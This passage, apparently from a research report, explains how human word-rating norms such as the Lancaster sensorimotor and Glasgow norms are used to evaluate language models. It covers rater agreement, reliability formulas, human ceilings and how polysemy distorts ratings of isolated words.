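# Using human word ratings to test what language models know about word meaning

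## Word ratings and how they came to be used to test language models

Psychologists who study language often ask people to rate words. A rater might see "market" and say how strongly they experience it through smell, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly). In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) had people rate the word inside sentences and found that fish markets bring smell to mind but stock markets do not. When a rater sees the word alone, researchers can't tell from the rating which kind of market the rater pictured.

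Psychologists call a published collection of such ratings, averaged over many people, a set of norms. Some norms have a single scale, such as concreteness, while others have many. The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms cover about 40,000 English words, with one scale for each of six senses and five parts of the body. Each scale measures sensorimotor strength, meaning how strongly people say they experience a word's meaning through that sense or body part. The Glasgow Norms have nine scales, including concreteness and the age at which people learn a word.

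The name "norms" comes from laboratory practice. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, explains that experimenters use the ratings to "norm" their materials. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people recognise emotional words faster than neutral ones. If the emotional words are also more concrete, a difference in speed could be due to concreteness. With concreteness norms, the researcher can choose emotional and neutral words that are equally concrete.

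Norms are also interesting in their own right, because they let researchers study a whole vocabulary at once. For example, researchers have found that a word's iconicity, the degree to which its form resembles its meaning (as in "slurp"), is related to the age at which people learn it, which bears on theories of how children learn words. Sensorimotor norms help predict people's behavioural and brain responses to words, and researchers have used them as evidence on whether bodily experience forms part of word meaning.

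The features that make norms useful to psychologists also make them attractive as tests of a language model. The scale is explicit, so it is clear what the model has to match. The answers are graded, so a score can distinguish a slight error about "market" from a large one about "lemon". The target is an average of ratings from people who disagree, not a single correct answer, which is a weakness as well as a strength. Where raters agree poorly with one another, nobody should expect a model to match their average closely, and Trott asks of such cases, "then what, exactly, is in a norm?"

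### Words with more than one meaning

"Market" is an example of polysemy, where one word has several related senses. It can mean a place with stalls or a system of buying and selling. "Lamb" is also polysemous, since it names both the animal and its meat. In homonymy, one word form has unrelated senses, such as "bat" the animal and "bat" the club. The two can be hard to tell apart, and Trott and Bergen use dictionaries to decide. They count a word as a homonym if the dictionary gives its two meanings separate entries, and as polysemous if it lists them as senses under one entry.

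One sense of a word usually comes to mind more readily than the others. "Table" probably suggests furniture to most people before it suggests rows and columns of data. Psychologists call this difference sense dominance. It matters for norms because a person who rates "table" with no sentence around it is likely to be rating the furniture sense.

### What a language model offers for comparison

A language model is a program that predicts words from the text around them. During training, it receives a fragment such as "The cat sat on the" and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which a large model has billions, to make the word that actually came next more probable. The model receives no separate explanation of what words such as "cat" mean.

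An old idea in linguistics, the distributional hypothesis, suggests why this might produce something resembling word meaning. J. R. Firth expressed it as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". "Trout" and "salmon" tend to appear near "river", "grilled" and "caught", while "mortgage" does not. A program that tracks which words appear near each other could work out from text alone that trout and salmon are similar things.

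A language model represents a word as an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that records which words it tends to appear with. Older programs such as word2vec produce static embeddings, with one list per word form, so "market" has the same numbers in "fish market" and "stock market". Newer models produce contextual embeddings, in which the numbers for "market" change with the sentence. Google's BERT is the newer model that appears most often in this research. Static embeddings correspond most naturally to ratings in isolation, where the rater saw only the word, and contextual embeddings to ratings in context, where the rater saw the word in a sentence or phrase.

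No number in an embedding is labelled "smell". One way around this problem is to train a probe, a simple statistical model that learns to predict human ratings from embeddings. The other is to prompt the language model, which means writing it a request in ordinary language and reading its reply. Trott prompted GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, with instructions as close as possible to those the human raters had received.

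Either way the researcher ends up with two columns of numbers, one from people and one from the model, and needs to know how well they agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It compares the order of the items and ignores the size of the ratings. If *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's place in the human order and its place in the model's order, then, provided there are no ties,

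ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose people rank four phrases for smell in the order fish market, flea market, housing market, stock market, and a model gives the same order but with the last two swapped. The rank differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. A model whose ratings were all one point too high would still score 1.

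### From predicting ratings to testing models

The first researchers to combine norms with word embeddings mostly wanted more norms. Ratings are expensive to collect. Assuming five seconds per judgment and the US federal minimum wage, Trott calculates that ten judgments for each of 40,000 words would cost at least $4,000 on a single scale, before the researcher excludes careless raters. Eleven scales would take 4.4 million judgments. A program that could estimate ratings for unrated words would remove much of that expense.

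Thompson and Lupyan (2018), in *Automatic Estimation of Lexical Concreteness in 77 Languages*, show that human concreteness ratings in one language can be used to estimate ratings in others. They took words that had human ratings in English or Dutch and fitted a regression to predict each word's rating from its embedding. They then aligned the embeddings of different languages, so that words with similar meanings had similar numbers. A regression fitted to English ratings could then estimate ratings for languages that had none. For Dutch words, the estimates computed from English correlated with human ratings at 0.75. That is a good result for a method that needs no Dutch raters, though concreteness is only one scale and a broad one.

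Researchers also began using the same procedure to test what information embeddings contain, rather than only to extend the norms. If a formula can predict a rating from an embedding, the embedding must contain information relevant to that rating, and if the formula consistently fails, the information may be missing. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (Utsumi, 2018) started from the complaint that little was known about what kind of information word embeddings encode. In a longer study, Utsumi (2020) tried to predict norms with many separate scales in order to compare different kinds of meaning. According to Trott's summary of the finding, information from text predicts the properties of abstract words better than those of concrete words.

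Other researchers used norms to improve models. In the preprint *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms*, Trott and Bergen (2022) describe work by Casey Kennington in 2021 that added the Lancaster ratings to a language model and raised its performance on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. Similar additions helped models detect metaphors. Trott and Bergen thought the approach promising but saw a flaw in the ratings, which were collected for words in isolation. A model given one set of ratings for "table" has the same information about look and feel for a data table as for a wooden one.

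In response, they collected sensorimotor ratings for 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences. They conceded that this might be too few items to improve a model like BERT, but proposed using them to test models, as a "challenge set". In this field, that means a small, controlled collection of items built to probe one ability. This set would test how much one could in principle recover about a word's sensorimotor properties from a model's representations, including how those properties differ from one sentence to another. They suggested comparing a text-only model such as BERT with models that had also learned from images or video.

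The abstract of the journal version, four years later, drops the term "challenge set" and describes using the ratings to evaluate or "probe" models. ("Probe" here covers any way of examining a model, which is looser than the technical sense given above.) By then, psychologists had begun to ask models such as GPT-4 for ratings directly, hoping to get norms cheaply, and those ratings had to be checked. Trott and Bergen describe small human collections like theirs as a "gold standard" for that checking. The comparison is much the same as the one they proposed in 2022, but a poor score now also gives psychologists a reason not to use the model's ratings in their own research.

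### Can text alone supply word meaning?

Obtaining word ratings cheaply would be reason enough to run these comparisons. They also matter more widely because of a dispute about grounding, the connection between a word's meaning and experience outside language, such as seeing or grasping.

The sceptical case goes back to Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which describes someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters that the learner has to look up, an endless loop that Harnad calls a merry-go-round. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses that his argument was aimed only at those programs. He even regarded neural networks, which include language models, as a natural candidate for connecting names to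 things, but he had in mind networks that learn from sensory input, which a model trained only on text does not get.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between the forms of language and something outside it, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system that sees only the forms cannot learn this relation, however much text it is given. They illustrate this with a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable and listens to two stranded people exchanging messages. It learns to predict replies well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is. Bender and Koller allow that a model may learn "something about meaning", including which words are similar, but they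 consider this an incomplete reflection of actual meaning.

The best-known reply is that this definition gives too much importance to pointing at objects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, observe that people understand "justice" without any object to point to. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" has little to do with what stamps look like. A stamp could be made of glass or be a barcode, as long as someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another. Text reflects those relations because people who had the concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements reflect gravity. Piantadosi and Hill still treat the link to physical things as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others, and they accept that models trained on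 more than text match human judgments better.

Both camps accept that text teaches a model something and expect that adding other kinds of input would help. They disagree about whether meaning consists of a connection to the world or whether that connection is only one part of it. In a 2022 survey of researchers in the field, reported by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), roughly half thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

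Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that the question should move from definitions to evidence, especially evidence about the concepts for which grounding ought to matter most, such as colour. Pavlick's own group gave large text-trained models the names of the basic colours and of 54 pinks and reds, matched to the actual shades. The models then chose the right word for distant colours such as navy well above chance, though far from perfectly. Smell and taste may be a harder case. Many recent models learn from pictures as well as text, but Trott and Bergen note that work on giving models sensory input has concentrated on vision and neglected those two senses. Models still have little besides written descriptions to learn from when it comes to smells such as that of a fish market.

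## Choosing a set of ratings and measuring how far people agree

Hundreds of published norms are available for comparing a model with people, and some of them measure something narrower than their name suggests. *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, by Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, reports one of the largest sets. More than 4,000 US residents rated words online from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The instructions defined a concrete word as one for something people can experience directly, through any of the senses or through their own actions. "Jump" is concrete because a person can explain it by jumping. An abstract word, such as "justice", is one people can explain only with other words.

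Most raters seem to have gone by sight and touch anyway. "Deafening" averaged 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, near the abstract end of the scale, although people in another study gave both words close to the maximum of 5 for hearing. Brysbaert and colleagues concluded that raters apparently can't take several senses into account at once. A model that rated "deafening" as concrete would therefore follow the instructions more closely than the raters did, but score lower when compared with their ratings.

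*The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by having people rate each sense separately. The researchers reused the concreteness word list and paid 3,500 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Raters answered the question "To what extent do you experience WORD" on six scales from 0 to 5, for touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and interoception (sensations inside the body, such as hunger). In separate sessions, they rated how far they experience the word by performing an action with the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the rest of the head, or the torso. Each list also contained five control words, such as "honey" and "republic", and the researchers discarded a rater's list if the ratings of those words correlated only weakly with earlier norms. The final set has 39,707 items, including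 two-word expressions such as "bus stop".

More detailed questions are harder to answer. In the concreteness study, 90% of raters said they knew the word "languidly", but only about half of the Lancaster raters did. Lynott and colleagues suspect that people become more cautious about claiming to know a word when they have to say how it feels or sounds.

*The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) covers fewer words but more kinds of meaning. It contains ratings of 5,553 words, including several hundred ambiguous words with a short cue to the meaning. Three of the nine scales concern emotion: valence (how positive or negative a word is), arousal (how exciting or calming it is) and dominance (how much in control it makes people feel). The others are concreteness, imageability (how easily people can form a mental image of it), familiarity, age of acquisition, size, and association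 with male or female behaviour. Each person who rated a word rated it on all nine scales, so differences between scales can't come from different raters. But the nine scales aren't independent tests. Concreteness and imageability correlate at 0.91, so a model that does well on one will almost certainly do well on the other.

Binder and colleagues published a set of 65 features in 2016 that gives more detail within each sense. Its raters judged, for example, whether the thing a word refers to is fast or slow, or hot or cold. The set covers only about 530 words. *Iconicity in English and Spanish and Its Relation to Lexical Category* describes a scale from −5 to 5 for iconicity, the resemblance between a word's form and its meaning. Negative ratings are for words that sound like the opposite of what they mean, such as "microorganism", a long word for a very small thing. *Iconicity ratings for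 14,000+ English words* (2023) covers most of the words a tester is likely to want, with ratings from more than 1,400 speakers of American English.

### Ratings of pairs of words

People can also rate how similar two words are. This suits embeddings well, because a program can calculate the similarity of two embeddings directly, without a probe. But it is hard to get raters to judge only similarity. In an older test called WordSim-353, "coffee" and "cup" score higher than "car" and "train", because coffee and cups go together even though they aren't alike. A model that learns from which words occur together will tend to put "coffee" and "cup" close to each other, which raises its score on WordSim-353.

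For *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) asked 500 native English speakers to rate 999 word pairs for similarity rather than association. About 50 people rated each pair, according to *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017). Only 222 of the pairs were verbs, so for *SimVerb-3500*, Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016) used the same guidelines to collect ratings of 3,500 verb pairs. On their scale of 0 to 10, "reply" and "respond" score 9.79, "snore" and "snooze" 4.15, and "stay" and "leave" 0.17. But if a model puts "snore" too close to "snooze", the tester can't tell from a similarity score which aspect of the meaning the model got wrong.

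Testers who want many kinds of rating at once can use psychNorms, a collection of 292 norms in 27 categories. Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, assembled it by screening 3,056 articles and combining what they found with existing collections. Some of the norms are word frequencies or the speed at which people recognise words, rather than ratings. The norms also overlap unevenly in the words they cover. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, found that coverage ranges from 703 to 79,671 words, depending on the feature. To compare 58 features on much the same vocabulary, they had to limit the comparison to 9,966 words.

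The table lists the main collections and a recent Chinese one, *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026).

| Ratings | Items | Scales | Raters | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness, Brysbaert and colleagues | 39,954 words and two-word expressions | 1 (1–5) | 4,237 US residents | at least 25 for most |
| Lancaster, Lynott and colleagues | 39,707 words and two-word expressions | 11 (0–5) | 3,500 people with English as first language | about 18 for senses, 19 for actions |
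| Glasgow, Scott and colleagues | 5,553 words | 9 (1–7 or 1–9) | 829 people from the University of Glasgow community | about 33 |
| SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues | 999 pairs | 1 | 500 native English speakers | about 50 |
| SimVerb-3500, Gerz and colleagues | 3,500 verb pairs | 1 (0–6, rescaled to 0–10) | 843 native English speakers | at least 10 |
| Chinese sensorimotor, Chen and colleagues | 3,000 words | 11 (0–5), plus overall bodily experience (0–6) | 378 native Mandarin speakers | at least 20 |

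### What to check before using a set

A tester first has to decide which aspect of meaning to test, and then check that the ratings cover it well. Even a large vocabulary can include few words for which that aspect matters. Smell is the strongest sense for only 216 of the 39,707 Lancaster items. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them, so a model's score on smell would depend mostly on how it ordered words for things with almost no smell. A tester interested in smell therefore has to pick the words deliberately.

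The choice of raters probably matters more for some scales than for others. The Glasgow raters were 72% female and about 22 years old on average, while the Lancaster raters were more evenly split by gender and averaged 35. Scott and colleagues compared their ratings with earlier English norms and found correlations of 0.93 for concreteness and at least 0.93 for valence, but only 0.62 and 0.66 for arousal. A model's score for arousal could therefore change noticeably with the choice of norms.

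Differences in instructions can cause bigger problems. *Concreteness/abstractness ratings for two-character Chinese words in MELD-SCH* presents ratings of 9,877 words that agree well with one earlier Chinese set but show no significant correlation with another, probably because the latter used different instructions and a narrow range of words. When Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) set out to ask language models the original questions in *Machine individuality*, they found that one widely used arousal study had told raters that 1 meant excited and 9 meant calm, then reversed the scale for publication. Anyone who copies these instructions without reversing the model's answers will get a negative correlation from a good model. For one set of valence norms, people had picked the most and least positive of four words, so they had to write a different question for the models.

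Testers working in languages other than English have a growing choice of norms. Bonin (2018) lists concreteness norms in Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, and researchers have produced versions of the Lancaster norms in French, Dutch and Italian. Translating the English ratings would be a poor substitute for ratings collected in the language itself. Interoception is the strongest of the 11 dimensions for 39% of the Chinese words that Chen and colleagues tested, against about 4% of the English items. Some of this large gap must come from the word lists, since the Lancaster list approximates a full adult vocabulary and the Chinese list consists of common words.

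Finally, a set should include the spread of ratings for each item as well as the average. The concreteness, Lancaster and Glasgow sets all include a standard deviation for every word, and Lynott and colleagues also released the individual responses.

### Averages in the middle of the scale

Suppose half the raters give a word a 1 for concreteness and the other half give it a 5. The average is 3, which would normally mean the word is moderately concrete, although no rater judged it that way. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from the average, is 2, about the highest possible on a five-point scale.

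Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, shows that raters disagree about much of the middle of the concreteness scale. Among 14,592 nouns in the ratings by Brysbaert and colleagues, only a handful average close to 3 with a standard deviation below 1. Ambiguity is one cause, since some people who see "deed" will think of a legal document and others of a heroic act. Pollock also doubts that the middle of the scale has a clear meaning, because it is hard to say what half-seeing or half-touching something would be. A 3 might mean that the rater has seen the thing but never touched it, or that the word has one concrete meaning and one abstract one. The same pattern appears in ratings of imageability and of the separate senses, such as sight and touch.

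Emotional ratings have a more sensible midpoint, neutral, but their averages can mislead too. "Sushi" averages 6.25 on a nine-point valence scale, which looks mildly positive, but its standard deviation is 2.77, so many people must feel strongly about it one way or the other.

This is a problem for anyone testing a model, because giving "deed" a 3 improves the model's correlation with the averages. Pollock advises researchers to use words with low standard deviations, preferably below 1. Following that advice strictly would leave very few abstract words. Only 275 nouns that every rater knew have an average of 2 or less and a standard deviation of 1 or less, while 2,888 well-known nouns qualify at the concrete end. It would also remove many of the ambiguous words that make interesting test items. It is probably better to keep the disputed words and report the score with and without them. *Contextual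 assembly of lexical functions in large language models* tests whether models can reproduce the variability of the Glasgow ratings as well as their averages.

### How closely raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the average correlation between pairs of raters. Researchers in language technology have often treated this figure as the most a model could achieve. On WordSim-353 it is 0.61, but by 2012 a model had scored 0.71. Hill and colleagues point out that automatically generated dictionaries still could not be trusted as much as those written by people, even though one might conclude from such results that the problem was nearly solved.

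The researchers compared the model with the average of all the raters, but compared each person with only one other person. This is unfair to the people, because individual quirks largely cancel out in the average. A leave-one-out correlation deals with this by comparing each rater with the average of all the others. For SimLex-999, Gerz and colleagues report 0.67 for pairs of raters and 0.78 for one rater against the rest. The best model at the time scored 0.74, so it beat people only on the first measure.

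Even 0.78 is not an upper limit. It describes how well a typical person predicts the average, and a model could do better than a typical person. To find the limit, one has to know how reliable the average itself is. If *r* is the average correlation between two raters and *k* people rate each item, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how well their average would correlate with the average of another *k* people like them:

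R_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Average ratings can be reliable even when individual raters agree rather poorly. When the average correlation between pairs of raters, *r*, is 0.3, the average of ten raters' scores has a reliability of 3/3.7, or 0.81, and the average of fifty has a reliability of 0.96.

Many norms come with Cronbach's alpha instead, which estimates the same reliability from the spread of the ratings:

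α = (k / (k − 1)) · (1 − Σs_i² / s_T²).

Here s_i² is the variance of rater i's ratings across the words, and s_T² is the variance of the words' total scores, summed over all raters. If the raters agree, some words get high totals and others low ones, so s_T² is large and alpha approaches 1. If they answer at random, the high and low ratings cancel out and alpha is near 0. When all the raters have the same variance, alpha equals R_k.

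Alpha rises with the number of raters, so a high alpha doesn't mean that any two raters agree closely. Lynott and colleagues report an alpha of 0.90 for vision and 0.85 for head actions, and call the reliability of all their scales excellent. With 18 or 19 raters per word, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that two individual raters correlate at only about 0.33 for vision and 0.23 for head actions.

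### The human ceiling

R_k is the expected correlation between two averages that both contain error. A perfect model would give the average of the whole population, which has no such error, so its expected correlation with the published averages is higher. This correlation, √R_k, is the human ceiling.

In the Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms, Trott and Bergen found leave-one-out correlations of about 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for actions, with at least ten raters for each sentence. The ceilings that follow are this report's own estimate from those figures. The Spearman–Brown formula needs the correlation between two raters, so the leave-one-out figures have to be converted first. In theory, one rater's correlation with the average of the other *k* − 1 is √(r·R_{k−1}). With ten raters, 0.64 then corresponds to an *r* of about 0.46, and 0.47 to an *r* of about 0.28. This gives:

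- Perception: R₁₀ = 4.6 / 5.14 ≈ 0.90, so the ceiling is about 0.95.
- Action: R₁₀ = 2.8 / 3.52 ≈ 0.80, so the ceiling is about 0.89.

It is easy to put 0.64 and 0.47 straight into the formula by mistake, which gives ceilings of 0.97 and 0.95.

Ten raters per sentence is a minimum. If the 283 participants each rated about 60 of the 448 sentences, the average sentence had around 18 ratings for perception and 20 for action, which would raise the ceilings to about 0.97 and 0.93. The calculation assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors, and it applies a formula meant for ordinary correlations to rank correlations. As a rough check, the theory predicts a leave-one-out correlation of 0.81 for SimLex-999 from its correlation of 0.67 between pairs of raters, which is reasonably close to the actual 0.78. Trott and Bergen excluded the raters who agreed least with the others,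 so agreement looks somewhat better than it would among all raters.

A ceiling applies only to similar people answering the same question. Most of the alphas Chen and colleagues report are above 0.8, yet their ratings correlate at only 0.62 on average with an earlier Chinese set that used the same 11 dimensions. A model could match one set closely but do badly on the other.

The estimates for the Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms also pool ratings across all the senses, and across all the parts of the body. Most words get high ratings for sight and low ones for taste (the Lancaster averages are 2.90 and 0.32), so two raters would correlate fairly well even if they disagreed about which sentences bring taste to mind. The ceilings of 0.95 and 0.89 apply to a model's score only if that score pools the scales in the same way. For smell alone, or for the differences between four sentences containing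 "market", the ceiling could be much lower, and a tester would need the individual ratings to calculate it.

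## What ratings of isolated words hide when a word has several meanings

Ambiguous words are too common to leave out of a test. Trott and Bergen cite estimates that 7% to 15% of English words have unrelated meanings and as many as 84% have related ones. The 84% figure depends on how finely a dictionary divides senses, but even a much lower figure would cover much of the vocabulary. Metaphor adds to the ambiguity. *How Polysemy Affects Concreteness Ratings* (Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of English texts that counted about one word in eight as metaphorical.

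"Table" can mean a piece of furniture, rows of data, or the act of postponing a meeting. Even the furniture sense varies, since polishing a table and lifting one are different experiences. The Lancaster norms have a single set of 11 average ratings for the word, covering all of these uses.

### What a rater might be rating

Suppose everyone would give the furniture sense of "table" a 5 for concreteness and the data sense a 1, and 80% of people think of furniture first. If each rater rates the sense that comes to mind, the average is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6. An even split would give the case described in the previous section, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. In general, when a share *p* of raters think of a sense they would rate *a* and the rest think of a sense they would rate *b*,

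mean = p·a + (1 − p)·b

SD = |a − b| · √(p(1 − p)).

Neither average describes a meaning that any rater had in mind, but 4.2 is more useful than 3. It is only 0.8 too low for furniture, though it is 3.2 too high for data tables. An average of 3 is off by two points for both senses.

These averages are also unstable. With 18 raters per word, about as many as in the Lancaster norms, the number who think of data tables varies by chance. The standard error of the average is 1.6/√18, or about 0.38, for the 80/20 word and 0.47 for the 50/50 word. A second group of 18 would typically differ from the first by around half a point, even if both groups rated each kind of table the same way.

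Raters may not behave this way. They might all rate the furniture sense, which would give an average of 5 and no spread. Or each of them might think of both senses and compromise, answering 4 for the 80/20 word and 3 for the 50/50 word. The averages would then be almost the same as before, but the standard deviation would be 0. Choosing words with low standard deviations, as Pollock advises, therefore removes words that divided the raters but not words for which every rater made the same compromise.

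### Rating one meaning at a time

One way to check this is to tell raters which meaning to rate. Gilhooly and Logie did so in 1980 for 387 ambiguous words, because they worried that rating words in isolation produced "spurious average values". Reijnierse and colleagues repeat two of their examples. On a seven-point scale, the two meanings of "organ" had similar averages, 5.39 for the body part and 5.64 for the musical instrument. "Device" averaged 5.08 as a piece of equipment but 3.43 as a method. In a companion study by Gilhooly and Logie, people who saw "device" alone gave it an average of 4.49.

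The average concreteness rating for "device" in isolation is what we would expect if about 64% of the raters had thought of equipment and the rest of a method. But the spread doesn't fit this explanation. The standard deviations were 1.91 for equipment and 1.71 for method, so a mixed group should have had a standard deviation of about 2.0. The standard deviation for the isolated word was 1.65, lower than for either meaning on its own. Perhaps many raters compromised between the meanings, or perhaps the people in the two studies used the scale differently. Either way, nobody could have told from the standard deviation that "device" has two meanings that differ so much in concreteness.

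Reijnierse and colleagues looked for the same effect in metaphors, which often describe something abstract with a word for something concrete. They took 96 nouns from a collection of metaphors and wrote a literal and a metaphorical definition of each. The literal definition of "growth" was an increase in the size or number of living things, and the metaphorical one was an increase in the success of a business or economy. Each of 230 American raters saw all the nouns, half with the literal definition and half with the metaphorical one.

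The literal meanings averaged 4.96 on a seven-point concreteness scale and the metaphorical meanings 3.32. Familiarity doesn't explain the gap, because raters found the two kinds of meaning almost equally familiar, and adjusting for the small difference still left a gap of 1.62 points. A tester who ignores which meaning is intended could make an error of that size, which is enough to make a fairly concrete word look fairly abstract.

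The researchers then compared their results with the ratings of isolated words that Brysbaert and colleagues had collected, which covered 94 of the nouns. The metaphorical meaning was significantly less concrete than the isolated word for 62 nouns. The literal meaning was significantly more concrete for 28 and less concrete for 8, with no significant difference for the other 58. Most raters who saw these nouns alone therefore seem to have leaned towards the literal meaning. Reijnierse and colleagues say only that the literal meaning "may be slightly more dominant" in such ratings. Their caution seems right, because one study used a seven-point scale and the other a five-point scale. Also, the researchers' dictionary had no metaphorical meaning for seven of the nouns, including "millipede" and "thicket", so people rating those words alone are unlikely to have thought of one.

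Other collections also show ratings changing with meaning. *CONcreTEXT norms* contains concreteness ratings of Italian and English words in sentences. For words with one meaning across those sentences, the gap between the highest and lowest rating was less than a point on average. For words with three, it was 1.75 points in English and 2.61 in Italian. Scott and colleagues collected ratings of 379 ambiguous words both alone ("toast") and with a cue to the meaning. No single pattern relates the two kinds of rating, so a tester can't correct isolated ratings by, say, subtracting a fixed amount from the rating of every ambiguous word.

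*What Are Abstract Concepts?* (2022) argues that most concreteness ratings measure how concrete a word form seems to people, whereas psychologists want to know how concrete a concept is. The difference hardly matters for "banana", but people use "growth" for at least two concepts, so a rating of the isolated word describes the word form rather than any one of them.

### The same word alone and in a sentence

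To go beyond concreteness, Trott and Bergen asked people the Lancaster questions about each physical sense and part of the body, showing them each word in a sentence. For each scale, they then subtracted the word's Lancaster average from its average in each sentence.

"Market" appeared in four sentences, two about places ("fish market" and "flea market") and two about finance ("housing market" and "stock market"). The ratings for the two places were closer to the Lancaster ratings of the word on its own, with a few exceptions. "Fish market" differed in smell and in the mouth and throat, presumably because people thought of smelling and eating fish. "Flea market" differed in the foot and leg, which fits walking between stalls. The two financial markets had much lower ratings on almost every scale, above all for sight, since people can see a chart of share prices but not the stock market itself.

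The raters who saw "market" alone apparently thought mostly of a place, so their ratings are badly wrong for finance. The ratings also miss details of particular kinds of markets, such as the smell of a fish market or the walking at a flea market, because a general idea of a market doesn't include them. Listing the two dictionary senses separately would fix the first problem but not the second.

"Market" is not a typical word, though. Trott and Bergen chose it for their preprint because its overall strength varied unusually widely from one sentence to another. Across all 448 sentences, the average absolute difference from the Lancaster ratings was 0.59 points on a scale of 0 to 5. That figure averages over all 11 scales, and for individual sentences it ranged from 0.23 to 1.6. The largest difference on a single scale was 4.25 points, for "jam" in "It was a traffic jam", so the word was near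 the top of that scale in one study and near the bottom in the other. The scale was presumably taste or something close to it, since people who see "jam" alone are likely to think of the food.

### How much of the difference comes from the sentences?

The Lancaster raters were paid online workers with an average age of 35, while Trott and Bergen's were students at the University of California, San Diego, with an average age of 20. So some of the 0.59-point difference between the two sets of ratings would probably remain even if the students had rated the same words in isolation.

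Ordinary sampling error would also produce some difference. To judge its importance, Trott and Bergen divided each difference by the standard deviation of the Lancaster ratings for that word and scale. The average was 0.64 standard deviations. For comparison, if two groups of 18 raters answered exactly the same question, and their errors were independent and roughly normal, their averages would differ by about

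√(2/π) · √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.27

standard deviations by chance. The actual difference is more than twice as large.

Standardising can exaggerate changes on scales where raters agreed closely. Lancaster raters sometimes agreed unanimously that a word has no smell or taste, which gives a standard deviation of 0. Trott and Bergen added 0.1 to every standard deviation so that they could still divide by it. On such a scale, a change of half a point counts as five standard deviations, and a change of 2.5 points counts as 25, which is about the largest value they report. These floor effects must raise the average of 0.64. They also change which sentences stand out, and the raw and standardised differences have a rank correlation of only 0.55. The raw figures are easier to interpret for most purposes, although they treat a half-point change in the smell of "market" as equal to a half-point change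 on a scale where raters disagreed widely.

Trott and Bergen also made a more convincing comparison, which leaves out the Lancaster raters. Using only their own participants, they measured how far ratings of the same word differed between sentences. When two sentences used the same sense, the ratings were about 0.9 points apart on the scale where they differed most. When the sentences used different senses, the gap was 1.37 points for words with related meanings and 1.79 for words with unrelated ones. Differences between students and online workers can't produce this pattern. The 0.9-point gap for a single sense will include a good deal of noise because it is the largest of 11 differences, but "fish market" and "flea market" suggest that it isn't all noise.

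### Which sense people have in mind

Earlier participants had judged which sense of each word was more dominant, so Trott and Bergen could test whether isolated ratings reflect the dominant sense. They used cosine distance, which compares the pattern of the 11 ratings and ignores their overall size. For example, if every rating for one use of a word were half the rating for another, the distance would be 0.

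The more dominant a sense was, the closer its pattern of ratings was to the Lancaster pattern for the isolated word. This relationship was statistically clear (p = .001) but small, with the distance falling by 0.01 for each step on the dominance scale. The effect was easier to see in the overall height of the ratings, which rose relative to the isolated word by 0.09 points per step, averaged over the 11 scales. Trott and Bergen conclude that the dominant sense influences isolated ratings more, and that less dominant senses tend to have lower sensorimotor strength than the isolated rating suggests.

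We would expect this if isolated ratings are mixtures. In the invented example, the furniture sense (5) is rated above the average for "table" alone (4.2), and the data sense (1) is rated far below it. But the same result could also occur if everyone rated only the dominant sense, because the less dominant sense would still be rated lower than the isolated word as long as it was less concrete. Trott and Bergen leave the question open, and add that people with different backgrounds or expertise may interpret the same isolated word differently. For example, a statistician and a carpenter might well disagree about "table".

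Dominant senses tend to be more concrete. Trott and Bergen measured the overall strength of each use in two ways, by its highest single rating and by the cube root of the sum of its 11 cubed ratings, which gives most of the weight to the high ratings. "Chicken" in "They liked the roasted chicken" and "ran" in "She ran the marathon" have high overall strength, while "case" in "It was a criminal case" and "drained" in "They drained the budget" have low strength. On both measures, stronger uses were more dominant, even after Trott and Bergen controlled for the strength of the isolated word.

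Sight and touch were the most informative scales, but their ratings correlated only weakly with dominance (0.19 for sight and 0.17 for touch), so other factors account for most of what makes a meaning dominant. The reason for these correlations is also unclear. Vividness may make a meaning come to mind more easily. Or children may learn concrete meanings earlier, and people may use them more often, which would make them dominant for reasons that have little to do with sight or touch.

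If people usually think of a word's more concrete meaning when they see it alone, whatever the cause, ratings of isolated words will make English seem more closely tied to sensory experience than it is in actual sentences. Compared with those ratings, a model's treatment of ordinary text will probably seem too abstract, even if the model handles every sentence correctly.

### Consequences for testing a model

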